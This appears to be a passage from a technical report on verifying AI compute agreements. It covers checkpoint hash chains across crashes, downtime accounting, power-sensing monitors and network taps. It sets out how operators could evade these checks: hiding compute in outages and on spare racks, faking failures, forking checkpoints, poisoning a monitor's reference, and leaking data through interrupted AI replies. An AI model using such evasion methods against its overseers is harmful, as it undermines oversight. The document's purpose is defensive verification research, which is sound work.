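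The length of the outage can still affect the audit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe a version for operators who can't store every step, in which the operator must prove the sampled steps before deleting the data. They treat a late proof as a failed one. An operator whose cluster was down for two days could miss the deadline through no fault of its own. A fair scheme would therefore extend deadlines during declared outages.

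### Lost steps and repeated steps

In the example, the chips spent 67 minutes on 200 steps that no link records. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would catch undeclared training by comparing the number of steps observed on the network with the number in the chain. They don't discuss crashes, and their test would raise an alarm here because the network devices would have counted 3,400 steps and the chain would contain 3,200. The verifier could ask the operator to declare the 200 lost steps and then check that the numbers match. The running total of operations would need the same correction if it were meant to account for chip use.

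If the operator published a link at every step, the record would include the lost steps up to the crash. The operator should add a restart entry after the last link, naming the checkpoint it reloaded, and continue the record without deleting anything. Steps 2,801 to 3,000 would therefore appear twice. Links at every step would also help with systems such as PHOENIX, which resume from memory without a saved checkpoint.

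If training were exactly repeatable, the two sets of weights would match, and the repeated steps would confirm the lost ones at no extra cost. Nobody could have published the right hashes without doing those steps at some point. In practice, the sets may differ for several innocent reasons:

- GPUs round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. By default, the order isn't fixed.
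- The run may resume on a different type of GPU or a different arrangement of machines.
- Faulty hardware sometimes flips a bit without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 such events in a run the size of Llama 3 405B.

Any of these differences would change the hash, so the verifier couldn't tell a rounding difference from a different dataset. Jia and colleagues' tolerance solves this only if the verifier has the actual weights to compare, and the crash destroyed them. An operator therefore has to make training exactly repeatable or save some of the actual values during training. Exact repeatability is especially hard for tensor parallelism. The repeatable settings that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues tested for it cut the speed of communication between GPUs by 64–89%, though they think custom software could recover most of the lost speed.

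*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) instead has the trainer log how it rounded its results, so that an auditor with different hardware can follow the log and reach the same hashes. To check steps lost in a crash, the auditor would need the log to have been stored somewhere that survived.

Shavit's snapshots would preserve some of the actual weights from the lost steps, because the host keeps a copy of the weights behind each hash. If each chip took one snapshot every ten days, Lablup's 480 training GPUs would produce about two snapshots in an average lost hour. The verifier could compare these with its own re-run of the lost steps.

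A tolerance also limits how much a match can prove. According to *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), the tolerance δ should be larger than the differences caused by hardware and much smaller than the distance between two separate runs of the same training. If the run resumes on different hardware, the verifier may have to raise δ. Several different checkpoints can fall within the same tolerance, as *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out.

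Even without any surviving record, the verifier can re-run the lost steps from checkpoint 7 to check that the declared data and code work, and to estimate how long 200 steps should have taken on the declared chips. But it can't confirm that the chips did those steps before the crash. An operator could run 50 steps, use the remaining 50 minutes for something else, then fake a crash and report 200 lost steps. If the operator had to publish a link every ten steps, it could hide only about three minutes of work this way.

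The verifier also needs a rule for audits that sample a lost step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would fail an operator who can't produce the data for a sampled step. They don't let the verifier pick another step, because operators could then delete whatever they wanted to hide. Applying this rule to lost steps would punish honest operators for crashes. The operator could instead recreate the step from checkpoint 7, but this works only if the training is exactly repeatable or the verifier accepts small differences in the result.

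Repeated steps can also look like fraud. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator could declare the same work more than once to falsely account for chip time, and suggest that verifiers look for duplicates and require them to be rare. Each crash creates legitimate duplicates, so the verifier should count those separately and match them to declared restarts.

### Resuming the same checkpoint twice

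A hash chain ties each checkpoint to the one before it, but it doesn't limit how many runs can continue from the same checkpoint. Suppose the operator reloads checkpoint 7 on the declared cluster and also copies it to a second cluster, where it trains the model on forbidden data. The declared run continues to checkpoint 8 and passes every test. Re-running the training would not reveal the second run, because the verifier re-runs only what the operator has declared.

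Restarts can hide this because an honest operator may load the same checkpoint many times. One job on Lablup's cluster failed 30 times in a row. Researchers also deliberately return to old checkpoints, for example to try different settings, so the verifier can't simply forbid using a checkpoint twice.

A counter in protected hardware could number the resumptions, going up by one each time the run loaded a checkpoint. The operator would have to include the new number in the next link. If the number jumped from 12 to 14, the verifier would ask what happened to resumption 13. The whole run would need a single counter, perhaps in a device that both sides guard, because an operator could get around a counter inside one server by loading the checkpoint on another. The checkpoint would also have to be unreadable without the counter. Even then, as with NVIDIA's key service, an operator who had kept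 an unencrypted copy could bypass the counter.

It would be simpler for the verifier to keep a single registry. The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues already includes an append-only public log for audit events, with a counter that fixes their order, and the verifier could extend it to resumptions. Before loading a checkpoint, the operator would register its hash and the machines that will use it, and receive a number. The verifier would accept new links only from the resumption with the latest number. Thirty failed attempts would appear as 30 entries, with at most one active. An operator who wanted a second run from the same checkpoint would register it as a separate run with the first one as its parent, much like the chain of trust in proof-of-learning.

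The registry can't reveal a second run that the operator never registers, so the verifier needs evidence from the chips. A licence tied to a named job could stop the chips from loading the checkpoint, if such a licence could be built. Shavit's snapshots could expose the second run afterwards, because its weights would match no declared transcript. At one snapshot per chip every ten days, a hidden run on 1,000 GPUs would leave about 100 snapshots a day. A hidden job on 480 GPUs during an 11-minute outage would have only about a 30% chance of leaving any, but a second run would have to last much longer to produce a useful model.

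This depends on every capable chip taking the snapshots. Shavit expects that some chips would have to be exempt at first, because the firmware can't reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate modelling. An operator could move the copied checkpoint to those chips.

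## Accounting for downtime: how much computing restarts could hide

A consistent chain of checkpoints shows that the declared model came through a crash intact, but it doesn't show what the chips did while the run was down. Compute accounting estimates whether the hours that the operator can't explain are enough to matter. Those hours include downtime and any other time when a chip was supposedly idle.

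### Idle time in a company's disclosure

Dean and Larsen designed their system for AI companies that want to prove they have slowed their research on more capable models. Each company would log the GPU-hours, GPU type and time window of every workload, along with the owner, code and datasets of each research job. It would convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours, sort the work into categories and estimate how much compute was idle. It would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and a third-party auditor would verify them.

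Idle compute means chips that are switched off or not in use. Dean and Larsen list three kinds: hot spares (machines kept ready to replace failed ones), downtime, and new racks not yet in use. Their example company spends 64% of its compute on research that makes models more capable and 19% on serving customers, while 7% is idle. In a second example, the company has moved most of that research compute to other uses, and they keep the idle share at 7%.

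An idle chip has no workload to log, so the company probably calculates idle time by subtracting the logged GPU-hours from the total. Any job missing from the log would then count as idle time. An auditor can compare a logged training job with its code and data, but has no such records for checking a claim that nothing ran.

According to Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), an auditor must check that the compute in view follows the claimed allocation and that the company uses no compute out of view. A machine that has gone down makes both checks harder, because the auditor knows that it exists but not what it is doing.

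Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method would not work against companies with a strong reason to cheat. They think extra auditing could keep the error at about 6% even then, though they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail". If the 6% is a share of all compute, it is almost as large as the entire idle category in their example. They estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. A company that hid another 6% would be using 21% of its compute for this research, 40% more than the cap allows.

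The definition of idle time also determines which excuses would help a company cheat. A cluster that repeats the steps it lost in a crash is in use, so the repeated hours presumably count as capabilities research and therefore toward the cap. The company would gain nothing by disguising forbidden research as repeated steps, but disguising it as downtime would remove those hours from the total.

### Checking the total

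Scher and Thiergart describe the same accounting for international agreements. A data center keeps a registry of what its chips did, the verifier checks the registry, and the data center then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. They call the last step "a non-trivial argument" for most ways of classifying workloads. The argument also depends on an accurate count of chips, since an undeclared rack would be missing from both the total and the registry. They suggest that inspectors count the chips in person and install cameras to make sure none leave.

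Baker and colleagues would estimate total computing from outside, using sensors such as power meters, so that the verifier doesn't have to rely on the operator's log. Their open problems include working out how efficiently a given workload could run on a given cluster and how much power it would draw.

An operator can hide work behind a slow job as well as behind a stopped one. Suppose a training job could reach 41% of the chips' peak speed, but the operator claims that it reached only 38%. The operator could then hide other work amounting to about 7% of the job's compute without taking any chip down.

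The flexHEG design by Petrie and colleagues would measure computing at the chip. It seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can see all data and instructions entering and leaving the chip. Groups of these second processors could certify that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train, or that nobody has trained a model above some limit on a particular set of chips, without revealing exact figures.

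With such devices, a verifier wouldn't need to estimate idle time, because a hidden job would add to the count. Restarts could still hide a training run if the processors counted each start as a new workload. Training a model only during the gaps in another run would take hundreds of short sessions, each far below any limit. The processors would have to detect that each session loaded the weights saved by the one before.

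### An estimate from Llama 3

Meta's figures for its 2024 Llama 3 run give a rough upper bound on how much computing restarts could hide. This is only an illustration, because the largest clusters are now several times bigger.

- 16,384 GPUs × 54 days × 24 hours ≈ 21.2 million GPU-hours
- 10% unproductive time ≈ 2.1 million GPU-hours
- 2.1 million GPU-hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 operations a second ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations

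That is about 8% of the 3.8 × 10^25 operations that Meta reported for training Llama 3.1 405B. Some of the inputs to this estimate are less certain than others.

| Input | Basis | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 GPUs | The most that the run used | Too high if the run used fewer at times |
| 54 days | The period of Meta's failure statistics | Shorter than the whole run |
| 10% unproductive | Meta reports more than 90% useful time | An upper limit, and definitions of useful time vary |
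| 4 × 10^14 operations a second | About 40% of an H100's theoretical peak | A hidden job might run slower or faster |
| 3.8 × 10^25 operations | Meta's total for the model | Includes training outside the 54 days |

The second and last rows don't match. At the assumed speed, 16,384 GPUs would need 67 days without interruption to complete 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so the 54 days can cover only part of the run. The GPUs would have completed about 2.75 × 10^25 operations of useful training in those days. The computing they could have done in the unproductive time equals 11% of that, which is a fairer comparison than 8% of the full run.

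The hidden work would equal that of about 1,640 GPUs running nonstop for the 54 days. That is slightly below the scale that concerns Baker and colleagues, thousands of chips running for several months. It is also well short of the 10^25 operations in Shavit's example of a forbidden run. An operator would need the downtime of at least four 54-day runs like this one to reach that total, even with no waste.

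### Nineteen minutes at a time

An operator who hid computing in restarts would waste much of the downtime. Ten percent of 54 days is about 130 hours, or an average of 19 minutes for each of the 419 unexpected interruptions. The declared run needs some of that time to recover, so the operator gains only if the run can recover faster than the operator admits. Even then, a second job must load its own state, compute, and save its state before the declared run resumes.

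The table shows what would be left under different assumptions about how long a restart takes. Thirty seconds is about how long PHOENIX took to swap in a spare machine on 512 GPUs, and five minutes is about how long it took to restart the whole job in the MoFa records. Ten minutes is close to the median restart time in the Beam report.

| Real recovery of the declared run | Loading and saving the second job | Left per interruption | Hidden operations | Share of 3.8 × 10^25 |
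|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 19 minutes | 3.1 × 10^24 | 8% |
| 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 13 minutes | 2.2 × 10^24 | 6% |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 9 minutes | 1.4 × 10^24 | 4% |
| 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 4 minutes | 0.6 × 10^24 | 1.5% |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | None | None | 0% |

The declared job took a median of 31 minutes to load on Lablup's cluster. A second job that took as long to load would not start within a 19-minute gap.

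These figures assume that every interruption has the average length, so they underestimate how much computing could be hidden if the lengths vary. Suppose half of the interruptions lasted five minutes and the other half 32 minutes. With 15 minutes of overhead, as in the fourth row, the short ones would leave no time for hidden computing, but each long one would leave 17 minutes. The average would be about nine minutes instead of about four. Interruptions on real clusters vary much more in length than this, so a careful cheater would wait for a long one.

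An operator could also reduce the overhead by keeping the second job's state in the main memory of machines that stay on during a restart, which avoids reading it from slow shared storage. The hidden work could be many small experiments rather than one large training run. Each fits on a single machine and can start within a minute or two. Thousands of these wouldn't add up to a forbidden large model, but they are the kind of research that Dean and Larsen want to limit.

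Larger runs lose more time, though mostly in pieces too short to use. Meta's engineers estimate that a run on about 100,000 GPUs would train 80% of the time if its operators restarted only the faulty replica. Over 54 days, the other 20% would come to 26 million GPU-hours. At the same speed per GPU, that is enough for 3.7 × 10^25 operations, nearly as many as it took to train Llama 3.1 405B.

But most of the loss seems to come from stalls of about three minutes that affect the whole run. With a failure every 18 minutes, these stalls alone take up 17% of the time. The healthy GPUs probably still hold the declared model in memory during a stall, so a second job would have little memory as well as little time.

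The faulty replica is a better place to hide computing, because its roughly 8,000 GPUs are out of the run for ten minutes during each repair. Over 54 days, those repairs would add up to 5.9 million GPU-hours. Even if a second job spent half of each repair loading and saving, it could complete up to 4 × 10^24 operations, more than would be possible in all the unproductive time of the Llama 3 run.

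### Spare machines and new racks

Restarts may not be the largest source of downtime, because some machines stand idle for much longer. Lablup's cluster always had three of its 63 machines, or 4.8% of its capacity, outside the main job. Gaps between the large training sessions took up about 3.4% of the other 60 machines' time, or 3.2% of the cluster's capacity.

Restarts and spare machines account for similar shares of computing capacity, but the spares are much easier to use for a hidden job. A restart gives an operator many machines for a few minutes, while a spare gives the operator one machine for days or weeks, so the job needs to load only once. One machine that Lablup's operators held back was out of the main job for about 33 days. It was running, so unlike a machine in repair, it could have been used for a hidden job.

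Switching spares off would prevent hidden computing on them, since a chip without power can't compute. It would also slow down recovery, because a spare can take over in 30 seconds only if it is already on. The faster a training run recovers, the more powered but idle machines the verifier has to account for.

A verifier could reduce the problem by asking operators to give spares declared work that they can drop at once, such as answering customers' queries. Those hours would then appear in the log as real jobs instead of idle time. For machines that are out of the run for a long time, Scher and Thiergart's proposal to limit bandwidth might help. It would let chips in a group of, say, 128 exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group, which rules out efficient training across many groups. Hot spares couldn't work under this limit because they need a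 fast connection as soon as they join the run.

New racks may be the most serious item in the idle category. They hold many GPUs with fast connections between them and can sit unused for weeks before entering service. Operators often run stress tests on new machines, so heavy power use on a new rack has an innocent explanation. A company with 500,000 GPUs and an idle share of 7% would have the equivalent of 35,000 GPUs idle at any moment, about twice as many as Meta used for Llama 3. If a large part of these were in one new hall, an operator could use them for an ordinary training run without having to work around restarts. Sensors that check whether an idle machine is really idle, such as those in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, would therefore be more useful on spares and new racks than on a cluster that restarts for a few minutes.

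### Whether invented failures would show

An operator who needs more hidden time could report failures that never happened. If failures are independent and the verifier knows how often to expect them, the number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the expected number, or about 20 for 419 failures. Sixty invented failures would push the total three standard deviations above the expected number, which would happen by chance in only about one run in 500. At 19 minutes each, they would hide at most 19 hours of computing, or about 1.4% of the 54 days.

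Short reporting periods weaken the test. In a two-week disclosure, the expected number of failures would be about 109 and the standard deviation about 10. An operator could invent 30 failures, or 28% of the true number, before the reported count was three standard deviations too high, compared with 14% over the full 54 days. The auditor should therefore keep a running total across disclosures.

Real failures also cluster. A faulty component can stop a run several times before anyone finds it, and one job on Lablup's cluster failed 30 times in a row. If failures came in groups of four, the standard deviation would double to about 41, and about one run in 14 would have 60 or more extra failures by chance.

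Uncertainty about the true failure rate is an even bigger problem. If the verifier knew the rate only to within 10%, that would add an uncertainty of 42 failures. Unlike random variation, this uncertainty wouldn't shrink as a share of all failures as the run got longer. In a rough comparison, published rates differ by much more than 10%.

| Cluster | Basis | GPU-hours per failure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 419 unexpected interruptions, 16,384 GPUs, 54 days | 51,000 |
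| Lablup | 17 failures, 504 GPUs, 55 days | 39,000 |
| Beam | 103 recoveries, 6,144 GPUs, 21.9 days | 31,000 |
| Meta's estimate | One failure every 18 minutes, 100,000 GPUs | 30,000 |

These sources don't all count the same events, which makes it harder to judge what failure rate is normal. At Beam's rate, a run like Llama 3 would have had about 680 failures. An operator with 419 real failures could invent 260 more and still match that rate. The invented failures could hide about 80 hours of computing, or 6% of the 54-day run. The verifier could instead compare the run with the same cluster's earlier record, but an operator who had invented failures from the first day would have distorted that record too.

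Sorting the failures by cause makes the test stronger. A GPU that fails for good leaves a broken part with a serial number, which an inspector can ask to see. A software crash leaves only log entries on the operator's own machines, so a cheater would probably choose that excuse. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, software bugs and communication timeouts caused 16% of unexpected interruptions. The same share of 419 interruptions is 67, with a standard deviation of about eight. Sixty invented software crashes would nearly double that number and stand out even if real crashes came in groups of four. The sorting would be imperfect because many hardware faults need only a reset and leave no broken part.

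Counting failures does not stop an operator from lengthening the real ones. Adding three minutes to each of the 419 interruptions would give the operator 21 hours, slightly more than inventing 60 failures would. The verifier would therefore also have to compare the length of outages. If the standard deviation were as large as the 19-minute average, the average of 419 outages would vary by only about 0.9 minutes by chance, so a three-minute increase would be noticeable. But the verifier would first need to know the normal length, and reported recovery times range from half a minute to more than two days.

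A simpler rule would avoid most of these statistics. The verifier could treat every GPU-hour that the operator can't account for as if the chip had worked at full speed on restricted research. An operator would then gain nothing by inventing failures or stretching repairs. But the rule would also penalize honest companies. Under a 15% cap, a company with 7% of its compute idle and no way to prove it would have only 8% left for restricted research.

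## Watching a machine while it cannot report: supply-current sensing and network taps

A company could avoid this penalty by proving that its idle chips really were idle. A machine that is down can't provide that proof, because its reporting software may have crashed or may not have started yet. An instrument outside the machine doesn't depend on that software. Researchers have tested one, a coil on a GPU's power cable, and have designed taps that would record a data center's network traffic.

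### A coil around the power cable

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Tom Kimpson clamped a Rogowski coil to the auxiliary power supply of one NVIDIA H200 GPU. The coil picks up the changing magnetic field around a cable, so it can track changes in the current without relying on the GPU's software. Kimpson sampled it about 200,000 times a second and collected 23.4 hours of recordings. He assumes that the verifier owns the coil, and that the operator controls everything that runs on the GPU but can't touch the coil.

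Some recordings cover idling, reading prompts, and generating text with a finished model, all of which an operator might declare. Others cover training, either undisguised or hidden in one of five ways. For example, the operator might alternate training with declared inference, or run both at once and let the driver divide the GPU's time between them.

Kimpson then fitted an isolation forest, a standard method for finding outliers, to the declared work only, so the verifier doesn't have to guess how a cheater might disguise training. The method divides each recording into five-second windows and represents each window by 25 numbers that describe the signal's shape but not its strength. Windows that don't resemble the declared work get a high score. Kimpson set the alarm threshold at the score that 5% of windows exceed in separate recordings of declared work.

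The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the windows of prohibited training, including the disguised kinds. Kimpson also ran it continuously over a day of recordings, with an alarm whenever three out of five consecutive windows looked wrong. The day included 188 bursts of training inside declared inference, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes, and the monitor caught all of them. An alarm was already on when 47 of the bursts began, and the median delay for the rest was 3.0 seconds. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the experiment was small, using one GPU and a model of only 168 million parameters, and the simulated cheater didn't adapt to the monitor.

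The results also depend on the reference, the recordings of declared work that the verifier compares against. When Kimpson used a reference that contained only text generation, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle, a failure the verifier would notice immediately.

A corrupt reference can make the monitor fail silently. Kimpson added 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds, to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the threshold. The monitor then missed the best-hidden training run completely and raised no extra alarms on declared work. It still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training, so it would have passed a test in which the verifier ran some training openly. Kimpson concludes that the verifier has to control how the reference is recorded, and should test the monitor with hidden work that closely resembles declared work.

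### An outage under the coil

The coil keeps measuring while the driver is down, the GPU is resetting or the machine is rebooting. If an operator claims that a machine stood idle from 10:00 to 10:11, the verifier can check the claim against the recording for those 11 minutes. Since the monitor reacts within seconds, it might cover a 30-second swap like PHOENIX's.

Kimpson's recordings include no reboots, hardware tests or checkpoint loading, so nobody knows how often an honest restart would set off the alarm. The closest evidence suggests that it would do so often. When Kimpson ran programs unrelated to AI, such as large matrix multiplications and memory-heavy calculations, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. This was correct, because the programs were not declared work, but hardware tests tend to run the same sort of calculation. Starting a job may also contribute to alarms, since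 the only text-generation windows the model flagged were the first windows of the five runs.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a similar coil on the same type of GPU and trained a classifier to sort work into training, inference and non-AI computing. The classifier was right 97% of the time on language models that were not in its training data. Their non-AI recordings include copying data from the host machine to the GPU, which is a large part of loading a checkpoint, but each recording lasts only five seconds.

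The table shows what a verifier might expect at each stage of a restart. The last column is an inference from these recordings.

| Stage of the restart | Closest existing recording | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Reboot or GPU reset | None | Unknown |
| Hardware test | Matrix multiplications and memory-heavy calculations | Alarm for most of the test |
| Waiting for a spare or a retry | Idle GPU | Mostly quiet |
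| Loading a checkpoint | Copies from the host to the GPU | Probably an alarm at times |
| Repeating lost steps | Undisguised training | Alarm, unless the reference includes the declared run |

An idle GPU's power draw varies. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured an idle A100 drawing between 62.9 and 96.2 watts. The card drew the least when it was cold with no program loaded, and the most when it had just finished heavy work. A GPU whose training run has just crashed would be closer to the second state. In the H200 recordings, the model flagged 0.1% of idle windows on one day and 9% the next.

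The model might also give wrong results for a GPU without power. It ignores signal strength, so its output would depend on the shape of whatever noise the coil still picked up.

A verifier could settle most of these questions with a few days of recordings. Inspectors would watch the operator restart machines for each of the common reasons and record the reboots, resets, hardware tests, checkpoint loads and first training steps. One day wouldn't be enough, because a reference that Kimpson took from a single session flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. The inspectors would build the reference from some of the recordings and use the rest to count false alarms. They would then hide short bursts of training inside a hardware test or a checkpoint load and check whether the monitor caught them.

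That last test matters because a wider reference may make cheating easier to hide. Hardware-style calculations and training received about the same scores in Kimpson's experiment, so a monitor that accepts one might accept the other. If it did, the verifier could leave hardware tests out of the reference, expect an alarm during each test, and ask the operator for an explanation. Kimpson's classifier raised no alarm in 57 minutes of non-AI work, so an alarm from the outlier monitor but none from the classifier would suggest a hardware test. The lack of a classifier alarm is weaker evidence, however, because Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier caught the hardest disguise only 48–88% of the time until they added a rule aimed at it.

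The declared run creates a similar problem because the reference for a training cluster has to include training. Kimpson found that once undisguised training made up 7% of the recordings used to fit the model, the model no longer flagged a separate run of full fine-tuning at all. The verifier would therefore need a second reference for outages, with idle time but no training, and would switch to it when the operator declared a stop or the heartbeats went missing. During an outage, the monitor only has to tell an idle chip from a busy one, which is easier.

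Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.35 hours of idle time. At that rate, the 8,192 GPUs in one of Meta's replicas would produce about 160 false alarms during a ten-minute wait for a repair. But the monitor was in false alarm for no more than about 0.1% of idle time, which corresponds to eight of the replica's GPUs at any moment, so a hidden job that set off alarms on a few hundred GPUs at once would stand out. Rebooting the whole replica could look just as suspicious until the verifier had recordings of honest reboots.

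A technician who replaces a GPU has to remove the coil, so the verifier would need someone present to put it back. The new GPU might also need its own reference, because Kimpson recorded the reference and ran the tests on the same chip.

### What a power meter can miss

An ordinary power meter would be cheaper and easier to install, but it measures how much energy a machine uses and ignores the fine pattern. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden computing such a meter could miss. The energy that a chip uses over some period is

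E = r₁C₁ + r₂C₂ + E₀

where C₁ is the number of declared operations, C₂ is the number of hidden ones, r₁ and r₂ are the average energy that each kind of operation costs, and E₀ is what the chip uses for everything else. The meter shows only E. On an A100, the energy per operation varied by a factor of about 25, depending mainly on the number format and the data. An operator could therefore run the declared work cheaply and spend the saved energy on hidden work.

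In the worst case, the hidden work could equal 116% of what the GPU can do in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster format. If the verifier can re-run the declared work and impose every other restriction the paper considers, the figure falls to about 6%.

During an outage there is no declared work, so only the uncertainty about E₀ can cover a hidden job. The paper puts that uncertainty at 41.2 watts, based on the range of idle states plus an allowance for meter error. The most efficient hidden operation used about 0.51 trillionths of a joule, so 41.2 watts could power about 81 trillion operations a second, or 26% of the A100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Over an 11-minute outage, each GPU could do the equivalent of almost three minutes of full-speed work while the meter still showed a plausible idle reading.

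This is an upper limit because the operations that used the least power in the experiment were multiplications by zero, and useful training would use more. A verifier who knew which idle state to expect could also narrow the range.

A meter for the whole building could instead be used to look for the power cycle of training. Large runs alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used simulated data to test a method that tracks this cycle as it speeds up and slows down. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

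When a run on the whole cluster stops, the rhythm should disappear, and the verifier could ask about any rhythm that remains. The method would help less when the operator restarts a single replica, because the other replicas would keep the rhythm going. It would probably also miss small experiments on separate machines, because they wouldn't share one rhythm.

### Readings from the GPU's own driver

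Data centers already have a simpler source of evidence in NVIDIA's driver, which reports power, temperature, memory use and several other measurements, including data traffic between the GPU and its host. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine of these readings once a second during about 117 GPU-hours of work on nine GPU models. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, but it was less reliable when an operator disguised the training in a way that was absent from the classifier's own training data.

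Like the operating system's heartbeats, these readings would continue after a crash of the training program and could show that another job had started. They would stop during a reboot. Once the driver was running again, they might show the checkpoint being loaded, since the memory and traffic readings should show the data arriving.

The readings also pass through software that the operator controls, and Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the operator could invent them or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume that the hardware protects the counters, signs the reports and checks the monitoring software at start-up. An outside power meter could partly check the readings. In their tests on a desktop computer, the driver's power readings broadly followed those of a smart plug at the wall, so a verifier with a meter could compare the two before and after an outage.

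*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) avoids the driver's counters because an operator with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress them. Its method sends the GPU a series of puzzles that take a predictable time to solve, so a late answer suggests that the GPU is busy with something else. A verifier could use this method to check that a spare machine is idle. The method wouldn't work during a reboot, because the GPU can't solve puzzles then.

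### Taps at the cluster boundary

A power sensor can show that a chip was busy, but it can't identify the data involved. Network taps, which copy the traffic on a link, could supply some of that information. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a "Secure Gateway Device" for the links between a data center and the outside world. It would work as follows:

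1. The device rewrites the parts of each packet's header that could carry a hidden message, and sends packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one either.
2. It hashes the contents of each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
3. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the operator can check that no secrets leave with the hashes.
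4. The operator stores the original traffic.
5. The verifier later picks some hashes at random. The operator delivers the matching traffic to a secure facility, which checks whether the declared workloads explain it.

As with training steps, checking a small random sample of the records is enough. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. Nobody has built the complete device yet, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months.

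*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a larger design that uses taps like these as its main source of evidence. The working paper, by Cankaya, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. The equipment is meant to be added to existing data centers without requiring rival states to trust the same chip.

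For clusters that serve customers, the taps could surround groups of a few hundred chips. Training is harder to monitor this way because the chips exchange so much data. The taps might have to surround the whole cluster, or the verifier would need extra taps on the internal links that carry results between GPUs and move checkpoints to and from storage.

### A checkpoint reload seen from the network

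If the operator keeps checkpoints outside the boundary, the network tap there hashes the whole file as it comes in during a reload. A 1,863 GiB checkpoint, the size of Olmo-core's, would take almost three minutes to pass through one 100-gigabit-per-second link.

In Cankaya's simplest design, the tap doesn't recognise files, so the operator would have to supply a list of which hashes belong to which file. The verifier could then select the stretch of traffic that contains the checkpoint, have the secure facility reassemble the file, and compare it with the commitment that the operator published before the crash. A match would show that the right checkpoint entered the cluster after the outage, but not that the machines trained from it.

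The verifier couldn't reliably detect repeated loads from repeated hashes, because ordinary network software may divide the same file into packets differently each time, which changes the hashes. Cankaya reports that custom software can make the division repeatable.

If the checkpoints are stored inside the boundary, the tap would miss the reload and might record only the commands that started it. A tap on the storage links would capture the checkpoint, but those links carry so much data that Cankaya expects such a tap to need random sampling.

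Even with full coverage, an honest reload could look incomplete. A storage tap would miss any data that a session reused from main memory, as some sessions did on Lablup's cluster, and a PHOENIX swap doesn't use the storage system.

The taps are separate devices, so they keep recording when a GPU server crashes. The gateway can make it hard for the results of hidden work to leave, but it can't prevent the work. During an outage, an operator could train a second model on data that was already inside and leave the weights there. Nothing would cross the boundary, and unless someone wiped the machines' memory and storage, the operator could continue from those weights in the next outage.

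Cankaya and colleagues describe how an operator could also leak information by cutting off an AI model's reply at a chosen point and blaming a hardware fault. Using Meta's failure figures, they estimate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 failures a day. Each interrupted reply could encode about 13 bits, for a total of roughly one kilobit a day.

At that rate, leaking a one-terabyte model would take millions of years, but a short message about whether an experiment had worked could get out within a day. The researchers suggest checking the recorded traffic for suspicious failure rates. The gateway could also garble the message by inserting fake failures that look like real ones.

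Small variations in the AI model's normal replies could leak much more. In the worst case, they could leak a one-terabyte model in less than three days, unless the operator makes the replies exactly repeatable.

### Malfunction or cheating

All of these instruments would sometimes raise an alarm for an innocent reason, which Cankaya calls the attribution problem. A hash might fail to match because the operator cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit, or the checking software had an error, and the mismatch alone doesn't show which. If the verifier accepts every excuse, cheating carries little risk, but if it treats every fault as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse.

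The MIRI design relies on deterrence, since a state that cheats in secret has a lot to lose from being caught even once. Deterrence only works if the other side can establish that an anomaly was deliberate. Restarts make this difficult because genuine restarts are frequent and often destroy evidence.

Cankaya recommends testing the system in advance to learn which false alarms are typical and where they come from. The two sides should also agree on a series of steps, each requiring more disclosure and investigation than the last, that ends in a finding of either technical error or malice. The working paper does not specify the steps.

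Suppose the coil records four minutes of heavy activity during an outage, and the operator says that it was a hardware test. The steps might be:

1. The operator hands over the test log, the repair record and the machine's boot count.
2. The operator repeats the test on the same machine, and the verifier compares the new coil recording with the old one.
3. If the recordings differ, the verifier asks for the network traffic to and from that machine around the time of the outage.
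4. If the traffic doesn't explain the difference, inspectors examine the machine.

The second step requires the verifier to keep the raw recording. At Kimpson's sampling rate, the recording would take up about 35 gigabytes per GPU per day, but only about 260 megabytes per GPU for an 11-minute outage. The verifier could therefore store just the features most of the time and keep raw data only from the time around each stop.

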